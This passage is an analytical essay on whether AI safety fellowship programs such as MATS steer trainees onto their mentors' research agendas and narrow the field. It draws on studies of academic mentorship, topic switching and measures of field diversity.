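A program could compare the applicants just above and just below its admission cutoff by checking, a few years later, whether each works on the agenda of the stream they applied to. If admission near the cutoff is partly luck, the two groups should be similar at the start.

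MATS has much of the data needed to answer this question. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) draws on applications from five cohorts, mentors' evaluations and alumni publications. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied, around 120 received offers and about 63 more were put on a waiting list. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 15-point difference between people offered places and people on the waiting list, a researcher would need about 160 people in each group. Three waiting lists the size of the summer 2026 one would be enough if few of the people on them later got in.

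Admission seems to involve a good deal of luck. In three earlier cohorts, the information in people's applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in how mentors later rated them. Kidd has written that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. So people just below the admission cutoff may be nearly as able as those just above it. They may still be less interested in the agenda, because mentors rank applicants for their own streams and look partly for a good match. A researcher could partly correct for this by comparing people with similar earlier work.

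What applicants do after a rejection is harder to account for. Kidd describes a world without such programs, in which junior researchers apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. Some rejected applicants presumably do this, and others reapply to MATS and get in. If they end up with a mentor on the same agenda, the comparison will make the effect of mentoring look too small. Others may take the rejection as a sign to leave the field, which would make the effect look too large. The researcher would therefore need to record later mentors and programs as well as later agendas.

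Rejected applicants also have little reason to answer a survey from the program that turned them down. Researchers can avoid this problem by using public profiles, as *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* did, or papers. Papers would help most, because they show the topic and often whether the mentor is a co-author.

### Comparing fellows who could have had different mentors

Some applicants could have worked with more than one mentor. A mentor in the winter 2023–24 cohort believed that at least one of his fellows also had an offer from another mentor. Such applicants are useful for testing whether mentors steer trainees, since they would all enter the field whichever mentor they got. Suppose an interpretability mentor and a control mentor would both accept the same 40 people, and the program assigns 20 to each by lottery. If two years later 14 of the interpretability mentor's trainees work on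 interpretability, compared with 6 of the control mentor's, the choice of mentor has probably made a large difference.

Without a lottery, this comparison is much weaker because fellows say which stream they prefer, so those who end up in interpretability probably liked it more to begin with. Fellows with different mentors can also differ in other ways. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked mentors to rate how much each fellow was motivated by reducing the risks from AI. Of the fellows rated 5 out of 10 or lower, 63% had a mentor at a frontier lab, compared with 27% of the others. MATS thought that mentors at labs either judged more strictly or had more fellows who were less motivated by this, and probably both. If fellows at labs and elsewhere differ in their motives when they arrive, later differences between them can't all be due to their mentors.

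A program that doesn't want a lottery could compare fellows who ranked the streams identically but were placed in different ones because a popular stream was full. Mentors' rankings would still affect who got into the popular stream, so the comparison would work best for applicants whom the mentor had ranked about equally. Any one cohort would have few such applicants.

A lottery would also not show how the mentor made the difference. The mentor may have convinced the fellows or simply worked for an organization that was hiring.

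### Asking fellows before and after

Asking fellows what they think is the direct way to find out whether a mentor changed their minds. Before fellows meet their mentors, the program would ask them which problems they consider most important, which agendas they find promising, and why. It would ask again when the fellowship ends and a year later.

MATS already surveys fellows at the start and end of the program, so adding such questions would take little effort. Its winter 2023–24 questions covered how strong fellows' views were, not what those views were. For example, fellows rated their ability to explain how their research would make AI safer, and the average rose by 1.25 points out of 10. A fellow could report that gain after adopting the mentor's whole view of the problem or after working out good reasons to reject it.

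The program should conduct the first survey confidentially, after admission. Applications are poor evidence of people's real interests, since applicants know that the mentor will read them. Answers can also shift for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Some fellows in winter 2023–24 rated their own knowledge lower at the end than at the start, and MATS suggested that they had used the scale differently or had realized how much they didn't know. Questions about particular agendas would be less prone to this problem than ratings out of ten.

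The main weakness of a before-and-after survey is that the field changes in the meantime. The number of BlueDot course participants working in AI safety rose from 18 to 123, for example, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022, before the follow-up, and brought a surge of interest in AI. Some of those 105 additional people would surely have entered the field without the course. Support for particular agendas also changes. Kidd described growing support for AI control in 2024, so a fellow who moved towards control that year may have been following the field rather than the mentor. Asking rejected applicants the same questions at the same times would help separate a programme's influence from changes in the field.

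No AI safety program appears to have published any of these comparisons with trainees' agendas as the outcome. *MATS fellow selection* covers 31 analyses, and its main findings concern how well the admission process predicts who gets in and how mentors rate them. Long-term results would be limited anyway, because MATS began in late 2021 and Anthropic's fellowship in 2025. Evidence on how mentors affect whole careers has to come from older sciences, where doctoral students have worked under supervisors for generations.

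## What do studies of mentors and students in other sciences show?

Doctoral students are in much the same position as fellows. Most arrive with little research of their own, work on a problem their adviser understands better than they do, and later need the adviser's recommendation. Many finished decades ago, so researchers can trace the rest of their careers through their publications.

### Leaving the mentor's topics

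Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied 37,157 mentors and students who published in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics or physics between 1960 and 2017. They tested whether good mentors make their students successful, which is hard to tell because the best mentors tend to attract the best students. So they grouped mentors who were similar on 11 attributes, such as citations, number of students and university rank, up to the year when one of them won a first scientific prize. Students who graduated before that year could hardly have known which mentor would win, so the winner's students should have been about as talented as the others. Both sets of students did start their careers at similarly ranked universities. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that the future winners' students had about twice the odds of winning a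 prize themselves.

They also measured how closely students followed their mentors, using topic dissimilarity (the degree to which a student studied topics that the mentor did not) and the share of all the student's papers that the mentor co-wrote. Students whose topics differed more from the mentor's were more likely to win prizes and to join the US National Academy of Sciences, while students who wrote a larger share of their papers with the mentor were less likely to do either.

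The size of the coauthorship effect is uncertain because the paper gives two different coefficients for it. Suppose two students are otherwise similar, but one writes 10% of her papers with her mentor and the other writes 30% with his. The coefficient in the regression table implies that the second student's odds of winning a prize are about 43% lower. The smaller coefficient in the text implies that they are about 26% lower.

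Ma and colleagues concluded that students do best when they break away from their mentor's research. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that "it's incumbent upon the mentee to branch out". This advice depends on branching out causing the success, which the study can't establish. The matched groups make it likely that students of different mentors were equally talented, but students of the same mentor may still differ in talent, and the more talented ones may be both more likely to leave the mentor's topics and more likely to win a prize.

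Success can also come before independence, because a scientist who wins large grants can afford to start new topics. Another problem is that the coauthorship measure covers the whole career. If two students each write five papers with their mentor, and one goes on to publish 100 papers while the other stops at 10, the mentor's share is 5% for the first and 50% for the second. The prolific one would look more independent even if she never changed her subject. The regressions control for citations and the number of coauthors, which probably removes only part of this problem. Ma and colleagues also suggest that frequent coauthorship with a mentor may make a student look dependent, so that the student gets less credit for work that is just as good.

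Ma and colleagues cite an older study of 62 highly productive mentors. When they named their most successful students, the mentors overwhelmingly chose those whose careers looked essentially the same as their own. If AI safety mentors judge the same way, a program that relies on their endorsements to decide who gets further funding will favor fellows who stay on their mentor's agenda, even when every mentor is trying to be fair.

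### Staying close enough to get a job

Trainees who are closer to their mentors are more likely to stay in research, which is a more modest kind of success. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 life scientists, mostly in neuroscience, who had each trained under a graduate mentor and then a postdoctoral mentor. They counted trainees as continuing in academic research if they later trained at least one other person, which about 60% never did.

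Liénard and colleagues measured overlap from the words in abstracts of papers published before the trainee's postdoctoral training ended. They counted the words, giving more weight to those that were rare in the literature as a whole. They then reduced the counts to 400 dimensions and calculated an average position for each researcher. Two researchers counted as similar if their positions lay in nearly the same direction. The team left out papers that the trainee and mentor had written together, since those would have made any trainee look like the mentor.

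Trainees who stayed in research resembled both their graduate and postdoctoral mentors more than trainees who dropped out did, but the stayers' two mentors resembled each other less. Liénard and colleagues interpret this to mean that trainees do well by combining two bodies of knowledge that few people have combined before. When they put all the factors into one statistical model, similarity to the postdoctoral mentor still predicted staying in research, but similarity to the graduate mentor added nothing useful. The number of people the mentors had trained mattered more than any measure of similarity.

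These results are compatible with the ones on prizes. Most trainees who stay in research never win a major prize, and the two teams measured overlap at different times. A young scientist may get a first permanent job partly because people in the mentor's field understand her work and know the mentor. She may then need a topic of her own to become famous. If that is right, a fellow who stays on the mentor's agenda improves her chance of a job and perhaps lowers her chance of doing something new later. Nobody has tested this explanation by following the same people throughout their careers.

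The synthesis result also leaves cause and effect uncertain, because trainees choose their postdoctoral mentors, and an able student may be more willing to go to someone in a distant field and more welcome there. Liénard and colleagues tested two other explanations: that trainees gained by moving to a more prolific mentor, or by moving into a mentor's thriving subfield. Neither factor significantly improved the model's predictions. But the researchers had no direct measure of trainees' ability before the training began.

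Evidence from mathematics and neighboring parts of physics and chemistry makes dissimilar mentors look riskier. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020), a study of more than 95,000 scientists, found that doctoral students did better with several supervisors than with one. But intellectually diverse supervisors raised both the chance that a student would later train many people and the chance that the student would train nobody. The life scientists with dissimilar mentors, by contrast, were less likely to train nobody. One possible reason is that they learned from their mentors one after the other, while a doctoral student with two supervisors may have to satisfy both at once. Differences between the fields could explain the contrast just as well.

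### When a leading scientist dies

People rarely choose when a leading scientist dies, whereas students and mentors choose each other. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) used early deaths to find out whether eminent scientists keep others out of their fields. They identified 452 leading life scientists in the United States who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. The median age at death was 61, and about two in five died suddenly.

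The team took the papers each scientist had published in the last five years of life as last author, the position life scientists give to the head of the laboratory. It then used software from PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, to find related papers by their keywords, titles and abstracts. Each of the scientist's papers, together with the papers related to it, made up one small subfield. Because the software ignored citations and coauthorship, a subfield could include people who had never worked with or cited the scientist.

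Azoulay and colleagues compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a leading scientist with 31,142 that had not. They chose the comparison subfields by matching papers by scientists who had died to similar papers by leading scientists who were still alive. For example, Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, had published a paper on yeast in *Science* in 1998. One of the papers matched to it was on the hepatitis C virus, from the same journal and year. The two papers had a similar number of authors, and both had been cited hundreds of times. The hepatitis C paper's last author, Alan Perelson, had finished his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. Azoulay and colleagues measured how the yearly number of papers changed after the death in one group and over the same years in the other. Anything that affected all of biology, such as a rise in government funding, should have affected both groups.

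After a scientist died, the number of papers by former coauthors fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields. The number by everyone else rose by 8.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5% to 15%, and within five years this increase had offset the decline. The increase was largest among the most influential papers, at about 38% for those that ended up in the top 1% for citations, while the least-cited quarter did not increase.

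Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and mostly did not cite the dead scientist. Few of them were beginners, since only about 1% of the papers in these subfields were by people publishing for the first time. The study therefore shows established scientists changing subfields, and provides little direct evidence about students choosing a first topic.

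Azoulay and colleagues found few signs that the leading scientists had deliberately blocked entry. Only three of the 452 had sat on a government funding panel in their last five years, and another three had edited a journal. So the team split the subfields in half by several characteristics to see where outsiders entered most.

| What the team split the subfields by | Change in papers by non-collaborators, lower half | Change, upper half |
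|---|---|---|
| The scientist's citations | +4% | +13% |
| The scientist's government funding | +1% | +18% |
| How closely the subfield's papers resembled one another | +22% | +7% |
| Number of the scientist's coauthors on funding panels | +14% | −8% |

The last two rows cover only the more highly cited scientists. Several of these differences are too imprecise to rely on, and the subfields in each half may differ in other ways. But the pattern suggests that a famous scientist's presence alone discourages rivals, and that after the scientist dies, a close group of former colleagues can still make the subfield hard to enter.

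In AI safety, a well-known mentor could have this effect without steering any trainees. His agenda would have plenty of researchers because many newcomers would apply to work with him, and it would have few competitors because people with a rival approach to the same problem would expect to lose the argument and would work on something else.

Former coauthors published less in the subfield after a leading scientist died, which may suggest that they had not fully adopted the scientist's agenda, since one might otherwise expect them to continue it. Some may have stayed in the subfield only while the scientist supplied ideas, money or equipment. That would mean people can work on an agenda for years without adopting it as their own. However, the coauthors included both former trainees who had gone on to faculty jobs and the scientist's equals, and the estimate does not separate the two groups.

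Azoulay and colleagues are careful not to say that science would be better off without its leading figures. The newcomers' total output did not rise, because their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Leading figures may also help a very young field by giving it shared assumptions and methods to build on.

### The cost of changing topic

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, found that papers have less impact the further their authors move from their earlier work, which may be another reason researchers stay on their first agenda. They measured each move by comparing the journals a scientist cited in a new paper with those the scientist had cited over the previous three years. A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions scores 0, and one that cites none of them scores 1.

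According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* (2025), 7.4% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work had a high impact, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. People whose work is going badly have more reason to move, so this difference alone would not prove that moving makes high impact less likely. But Hill and colleagues also found a penalty among researchers who changed topic in response to outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of them presumably moved because of those events, whatever the state of their old projects. The penalty also appeared across fields and career stages.

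Some of the pivot penalty may come from how science rewards people rather than from a loss of skill. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside reviewer of an earlier version suggested that the rewards for changing topic may arrive later, or that journals' preferences may have changed. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields and thought the paper had not sufficiently explored the benefits of moving. Even a delay in recognition is a drawback for someone deciding whether to change agendas.

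Staying on a narrow subject benefits researchers most early in their careers. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* (2022) compares the same biomedical researchers at different times. When a researcher became more specialized by one standard deviation, a large change, each paper received about 25% more citations. The gain was smaller for people further along in their careers. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019) reports that the most productive scientists changed topic less often than others in their first 12 years and more often later. Low productivity may cause the early switching, though, since people also change topic when the old one is too difficult to produce results.

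Changing disciplines can put people at a disadvantage even before their careers begin. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) covers applications to every doctoral program at a large research university from 2013 to 2023. People who applied outside their earlier discipline were 1.3 percentage points less likely to get in than others with similar grades and test scores. A comparison of results for people who applied to several programs in the same year suggests that the change of discipline itself lowered their chances. MATS's scoring system, which gave less credit for distant research experience, could have a similar effect.

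Together, these findings mean a host may need to influence a trainee only once. Suppose the physicist who wanted to study large groups of AI systems took her mentor's project because it was easier to start. Two years later, she knows its methods, has published papers on it and expects her next paper would do worse if she changed subject, so she stays even though nobody is pressing her to.

How much she would lose depends on how far she moves. Two AI safety agendas may use the same programming skills and cite papers from the same conferences, so a move between them would look very small on the measure Hill and colleagues used. Her move from physics into AI safety was probably much longer. After that, she might be reluctant to make even a small move, but the studies of topic changes did not test this.

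Scientists can also keep working on one subject while they take up others. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* (2012) traces the topics of 43 physicists who studied condensed matter (solids and liquids). They worked on 189 topics for only 3.7 years on average, on 149 for about 15 years, and on another 121, nearly three each, for most of their careers. A physicist who still worked on a first topic after 20 years could therefore have started several others. Likewise, an AI safety researcher may keep publishing on a mentor's agenda while she builds her own, and a survey that records only one agenda per person would miss that she works on both.

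### What carries over to a three-month fellowship

The most obvious difference is that a doctoral student works under an adviser for years, while a fellow has about three months before any extension. If mentors influence people mainly through long contact, a fellowship should influence them much less than a doctorate does.

But the timing of the contact may matter as well as its length. Among the life scientists with two mentors, the later mentor was a better predictor of a trainee's career than the earlier one. Liénard and colleagues think this is because scientists acquire the contacts and publications they need for a permanent job during their postdoctoral years. A fellowship can come at a similar moment for someone looking for a first job in AI safety. It may also be when a newcomer first has to pick a problem in the field, before looking at many others. That could give a three-month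 fellowship more influence than its length suggests, although no one has compared fellows who had already chosen a problem with fellows who had not.

Many fellows also arrive with graduate training under another adviser, often in a very different field from their mentor's. The results from the life sciences suggest that these fellows do best when they combine what they learned from both. The physicist's original idea did this by applying statistical physics to groups of AI systems. If her mentor's project makes no use of her physics, she loses the advantage that a trainee with two dissimilar mentors is supposed to have.

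The older sciences also measure success by prizes, citations and the number of people someone trains. A researcher could do well on all three without making AI any safer, and all three take a long time to accumulate. Ma and colleagues found that the students of future prizewinners at first received fewer citations than the students of similar mentors (28 a year compared with 37), and moved ahead only about ten years after graduating. MATS's first fellows took part less than five years ago, so ranking mentors by their alumni's citations today could put them in the wrong order.

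Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results outside the life sciences. They expect insiders to take over more easily where research needs expensive equipment, and newcomers to enter more easily where people work alone or in very small groups. AI safety has both kinds of research. Someone with a new theory of how AI agents reason can start with little more than a computer, but anyone who wants to run large experiments on advanced models depends on whoever pays for the computing.

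Fellowships could still borrow some of the methods. A program could compare the words in its alumni's later papers with those in their mentors' papers, leaving out joint work as Liénard and colleagues did. To separate selection from training, it would also have to run the same comparison on rejected applicants. But a shared vocabulary does not mean a shared agenda. The outsiders who entered a dead scientist's subfield worked on its central questions with ideas from elsewhere, and PubMed's software still counted their papers as closely related to his. Similarly, a former fellow who spent years arguing that her mentor's approach to interpretability could not work would use most of the same words as the mentor. Someone who knows the field would have to read the papers to tell her apart from a loyal follower.

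## When does steering individual trainees narrow a whole field?

Even if somebody read all those papers and found that every former trainee was still following their host's agenda, the field could be as varied as before. If four hosts of equal size each train the same number of people, and every trainee stays with their host's agenda, each agenda still has a quarter of the researchers, although trainees who wanted to work on something else have lost out.

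Hosts narrow a field when they give its larger agendas a greater share of newcomers than those agendas already have of researchers. Splitting places unevenly doesn't narrow a field by itself. If 70% of researchers work on one agenda and a program sends all its trainees to a smaller rival, the field becomes more balanced. A field can also stay narrower than it would have been because new approaches have no host. If every host works on one of four existing agendas, a newcomer with a fifth approach has to join one of them or work alone, and probably nobody else learns the approach.

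### Measuring variety

Imagine a field with 97% of its researchers on one agenda and 1% on each of three others. Anyone who simply counts agendas would call it as varied as a field with four equal ones. The *effective number of agendas*, N, takes their sizes into account. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the agendas' shares of the field, then

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

If four agendas each have 25% of the researchers, each squared share is 0.0625, the squares add up to 0.25, and N is 4. In the lopsided field, N is about 1.1. The sum of the squares is also the chance that two researchers picked at random work on the same agenda.

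A hypothetical field has 500 researchers, with 125 on each of four agendas, and 300 trainees arrive in five cohorts of 60. The table shows how the field changes under different assumptions about which agendas the trainees join. The 44% figure is the share of MATS fellows who worked on interpretability in winter 2023–24. MATS has since tried to reduce that share.

| What the 300 trainees do (invented numbers) | Agenda A's final share | Effective number |
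|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the four agendas, and all stay | 25.0% | 4.0 |
| 44% join A and the rest spread evenly, and all stay | 32.1% | 3.9 |
| 44% join A and the rest spread evenly, but half of each group later moves evenly to the other three agendas | 27.4% | 4.0 |
| All join A and stay | 53.1% | 2.8 |
| All join A, but half later leave the field | 42.3% | 3.4 |
| All join A, but half later move evenly to the other three agendas | 34.4% | 3.8 |

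The field changes slowly because the 300 trainees join 500 researchers who are already there. If 44% of the trainees choose agenda A, it ends up with 257 of the 800 researchers, and the effective number of agendas hardly changes. The field becomes much narrower only if nearly all the trainees choose the same agenda.

The field narrows less if only some trainees stay with their host's agenda, but how much less depends on where the others go. If half of A's trainees leave the field, A is still by far the largest agenda, but if they move to the other three agendas instead, the field is nearly as balanced as it was at the start. A program that sends everyone to one host may therefore do little lasting harm to the field's variety if it also makes changing agendas easy. Even when places are split evenly among hosts, the field can become unbalanced if one host keeps nearly all its trainees while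 the others lose half of theirs.

A fall in the effective number doesn't prove that hosts caused it. Suppose 60% of the trainees would have chosen A on their own. The effective number would then have fallen to 3.7, so a program that placed only 44% of them on A kept the field more varied than it would have been.

The reverse mistake is also possible. Suppose 50 of the 300 trainees would have developed a fifth agenda, but no host would take it, so they spread evenly over the existing four. The effective number stays at 4.0, so a before-and-after comparison would show no change. With a host for the fifth agenda, the number would have risen to about 4.5. This case is closer to Adam Shimi's 2022 complaint, which was mainly about approaches that nobody had yet developed.

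The measure also doesn't account for how different the agendas are. Four approaches to interpretability would count as four agendas, even though a single discovery about neural networks might undermine all of them. It gives very little weight to small groups, too. If ten people in the field of 500 start a new agenda, the effective number rises only from 4.0 to about 4.2, however original their idea is.

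### When trainees become mentors

In the example, the trainees never train anyone themselves. Once they do, each cohort affects where the next one can go.

The simplest assumption is that newcomers join each agenda in proportion to its current share. Suppose a field starts with four researchers, each with a separate agenda. If the first newcomer happens to join the second agenda, it then has two of the five people and a 40% chance of attracting the next one. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. Agendas that attract people early by chance tend to keep their lead, even though no agenda is better than the others. After a long time, the squared shares add up to 0.4 on average, which corresponds to an effective number of 2.5 agendas.

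If the same process starts with 125 people on each agenda, chance has almost no effect, and the corresponding number is 3.98. Chance therefore matters most while a field is small. In AI safety, the relevant size is the number of people who can supervise newcomers, which is much smaller than the number of researchers. MATS had only seven mentors in summer 2022.

One agenda can take over if large agendas attract more than their share of newcomers. Suppose agenda A starts with 30% of a field, three others have 23.3% each, and newcomers choose in proportion to the square of each agenda's share. A gets 35.5% of the first newcomers and has 33% of the field once it has doubled in size. After five doublings, A has 68%, and the effective number of agendas has fallen from 3.9 to 2.0.

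That would take a long time at the field's present rate of growth. The *Methodology* page of Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety puts growth at around 20% a year. At that rate, the field would double about every four years, and five doublings would take 19 years. The takeover would be faster if many researchers left each year and newcomers replaced them. It would stop if programs gave every agenda the same number of places, because small agendas would then grow faster than large ones.

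MATS has a lot of control over how many fellows each mentor gets, as Filan and Kidd describe in *MATS Mentor Selection* (2025). For the winter 2024–25 program, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows in total, and MATS expected to accept 80. Twelve advisers from existing safety organizations, companies' safety teams, policy institutes and funders rated the prospective mentors, and MATS allocated fellows partly based on these ratings. People established in a field may find it easier to see the value of work they already know. MATS suspected some bias of this kind and accepted a few lower-rated mentors to add variety.

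Counting mentors can give the wrong impression of a program's mentor portfolio. In the same cohort, MATS accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor. But interpretability accounted for a larger share of fellows than of mentors, so interpretability mentors must have taken more fellows on average than other mentors.

It is harder to say whether former fellows pass on their mentors' agendas. Jesse Hoogland and Nina Panickssery were both fellows who became mentors, but Hoogland mentored on an agenda he had helped start. Most mentors in winter 2023–24 were new to the role, which weakens the feedback if they trained elsewhere. MATS does not appear to have published how many of its mentors are former fellows, or how many of those teach the agenda they learned.

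The feedback is also easy for organizers to miss. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* called the program's approach to impact "greedy", meaning that MATS concentrated on improving the next program and put little effort into later ones. That makes sense when good applicants are waiting and money is short, but organizers who work this way can miss an imbalance that looks harmless in one cohort and builds up over ten.

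### How large MATS is compared with the field

MATS warned that it might unintentionally steer the field because it had about 60 fellows when the field had about 500 technical researchers, a ratio of 12%. Both numbers have since grown. MATS had 120 fellows in summer 2026. One count of people at AI safety organizations put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 600 in 2025, though it left out many academics who work on safety but don't call it that. If the field has grown by 20% a year from MATS's own estimate of 500, it had nearly 800 technical researchers by summer 2026. On these figures, one cohort now equals 15% to 20% of the field.

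MATS is also moving to three fellowships a year, with its first autumn program in 2026. If each were as large as the summer one, 360 people would go through the program each year. A field of 800 that grows by 20% a year gains only 160 people, so most of those fellows can't be net additions to it. Some already work in the field when they apply, some replace people who leave, and others go into governance or biosecurity, or don't stay. Still, a program of this size probably trains a large share of the people who enter technical AI safety.

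This makes MATS's choice of mentors important over several years, although no single cohort could change much. If a cohort of 120 entered a field of 800 with four equal agendas, and 44% of its members joined agenda A, the effective number of agendas would fall only from 4.00 to 3.99.

Other programs could offset MATS's influence, but only if they use different mentors. In winter 2023–24, some MATS mentors said they would otherwise have mentored for another program. At the time, Constellation was running the Astra Fellowship and a program for visiting researchers in Berkeley. Several fellowships that draw on the same mentors offer newcomers more places but not many more agendas.

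MATS's share also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on what it calls iterative alignment, adjusting AI models until their output is acceptable. Most of them are on the teams at AI companies that finish training a model before its release. Counting them would nearly double the field and halve MATS's share of it. It would also make the field look far more concentrated. If 500 people worked on iterative alignment and another 500 were spread evenly over 50 other agendas, the effective number of agendas would be only 3.9.

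### How the field's composition has changed

Nobody seems to have recorded which agenda each AI safety researcher works on from year to year. The nearest substitute is a count of papers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts, and identified 2,182 as AI safety research. They mainly studied how seldom safety research deals with racism, but they also recorded what topics it covered.

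| Subject | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Share of safety papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and related work on understanding models | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Attacking, defending and constraining models, and assessing threats | 18% | 60% |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 0.6% |

Agent foundations almost disappeared as a share of safety papers between 2020 and 2025 because the total grew from 34 to 1,282, while the number on agent foundations only went from about six to about eight. Interpretability's share also fell, although the number of papers rose from 19 to about 417.

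The effective number of topic groups in safety research probably rose between 2020 and 2025. Silva and Oduro divide the research into seven groups. In 2020, more than half the papers were in one group, so the effective number can't have been higher than 2.8. It was about 4 in 2025, if the papers on attacks, defenses, constraints and threats were divided among their three groups in the same proportions as over the whole period. Published safety research became more balanced while agent foundations, one of its theoretical approaches, shrank to almost nothing. Anyone who thinks agent foundations is the most promising approach will see its decline as a serious loss.

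These figures are weak evidence about the people who go through fellowships. There were so few papers in 2020 that one more or less changes a share by three percentage points. Silva and Oduro also left out workshop papers and work published only as a preprint or blog post, where much of the newest safety research appears. They found only two conference papers on AI control in six years, whereas the *Shallow review* lists 22 publications on control for 2025 alone. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) addresses this gap by adding preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to its collection of 1,780 safety papers. But earlier surveys had already identified those laboratories and researchers, so this method may miss newcomers with an unfamiliar approach.

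The definition of safety also makes a large difference. Silva and Oduro compared their results with an earlier classification of papers from many of the same conferences. They counted only 27% of its safety papers as safety, mainly because the earlier definition included general work on making AI systems reliable.

The *Shallow review* covers blog posts and preprints as well as conference papers, and shows a more varied field. It lists roughly 770 publications under 74 agendas, not counting a separate list for each company. Interpretability accounts for about a quarter of them, tests of models for nearly another quarter, and theory for about 8%, including ten publications on agent foundations. The effective number of categories is about 6 when the publications are grouped into the review's ten broad areas, and about 42 when each agenda is treated separately. Both figures are valid, so critics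 and defenders of the field could each cite the one that supports their case.

The reviews can't show a trend either. The team changed its categories in 2025 and collected about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. It attributes the increase partly to growth in the field and partly to a more thorough search.

There is more direct evidence about who was available to host newcomers in research on agency. In a 2025 online discussion, a commenter thought that only two of MATS's five mentors on "agency" at the time worked on the principles of how agency works, while two others worked on AI agents and one mostly on AI consciousness and welfare. The commenter recalled six mentors on the theory of agency in an early cohort, when MATS had fewer mentors overall. In a separate online exchange, someone from MATS described a growing shift among its mentors and agendas from theory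 towards experiments.

The commenter was unsure which early cohort it was, and the figures rest on one person's judgment of what counts as theory, not a careful survey. But a fall from six mentors to two would matter more than a fall in papers, because it would limit how many newcomers can learn the approach. MIRI's change of priorities also removed another host for agent foundations. Newcomers still have some options, as MATS offers a theory track in autumn 2026 and Iliad and PrincInt run their own programs.

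Without knowing who applied to mentor, an outsider can't tell how much of this change MATS chose. MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% of them for winter 2026, so it could have accepted more theorists if enough good ones applied. It may have turned theorists away, or they may have stopped offering to mentor.

### Other reasons for a field to narrow

Fellowships are only one influence on what researchers study. Some changes at conferences began with the AI models themselves. Silva and Oduro link the growth of research on attacks and safeguards to the release of chat models, which gave researchers something new to test. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a study of emerging topics, gives a similar explanation for the growth of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the exact procedures inside a neural network.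 The number of papers on it grew 3.7 times, to 100 in 2025. The study attributes this to the spread of large models into areas such as medicine and law, where people need to know why a system gave a particular answer. It found no similar topic that had declined to make room.

MATS could not have caused the shift at conferences through its fellows' own papers. It credits them with over 200 publications, which would be only about a tenth of the safety papers at the ten conferences even if all of them were safety papers published there. Interpretability's share at the conferences also fell over a period when nearly half of one MATS cohort worked on it, so the conferences moved away from MATS's emphasis. Fellowships may have had more influence on agendas whose papers mostly appear elsewhere, such as AI control.

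In some cases, funding is a more plausible cause of narrowing than mentorship, because a few donors support many of the hosts. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. A small circle of donors also funds training programs, including MATS. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that research has gathered in a few small clusters but does not measure how concentrated the field is.

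The influence of funders is hard to separate from that of mentors, because funders' enthusiasm for the mentors can affect how many trainees a program takes. If a donor prefers one agenda, the mentors who work on it can accept more trainees, who then appear to have followed their mentors.

Students can also steer their supervisors. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who both study language models, wrote in 2024 that demand from students looking for advisers had pushed some academics into mechanistic interpretability. Such demand could narrow the field even if no host organization steered its trainees.

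Jobs at AI companies also draw people towards certain subjects. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models. Companies can then influence which questions their staff take up. A former OpenAI employee said the company's publication review affects which projects people are willing to start, because they may not be allowed to publish the results.

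Many newcomers have also learned a common way of thinking before they meet a mentor. Ahmed and colleagues (2023) studied how the AI safety "epistemic community," as they call it, develops and keeps its shared values and methods. They argue that its web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions reinforce one another and hold the community together. Their study did not cover mentorship, so it can't show how much fellowships add. But it suggests that fellows and mentors who share assumptions may both have learned them from the same forums and papers.

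To separate these causes, a researcher could compare former fellows with people who entered the field in the same years without a fellowship. If both groups moved towards the same agendas, then models, money or jobs would be a more likely explanation than the fellowships. Google DeepMind could provide another test. According to Transformer, it has pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, and its researchers have trained many newcomers in that field. If most of those people now follow the company to other subjects, the jobs probably mattered more than the training. If they carry on with it elsewhere, their mentors' influence has lasted even as the company's interest has declined.

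## Is it a mistake to put newcomers on established agendas?

Starting newcomers on their mentors' agendas could be worthwhile even if it narrows the field. Newcomers have to learn research somehow, and the field might gain more from their skill than it loses in variety.

### The case for apprenticeship

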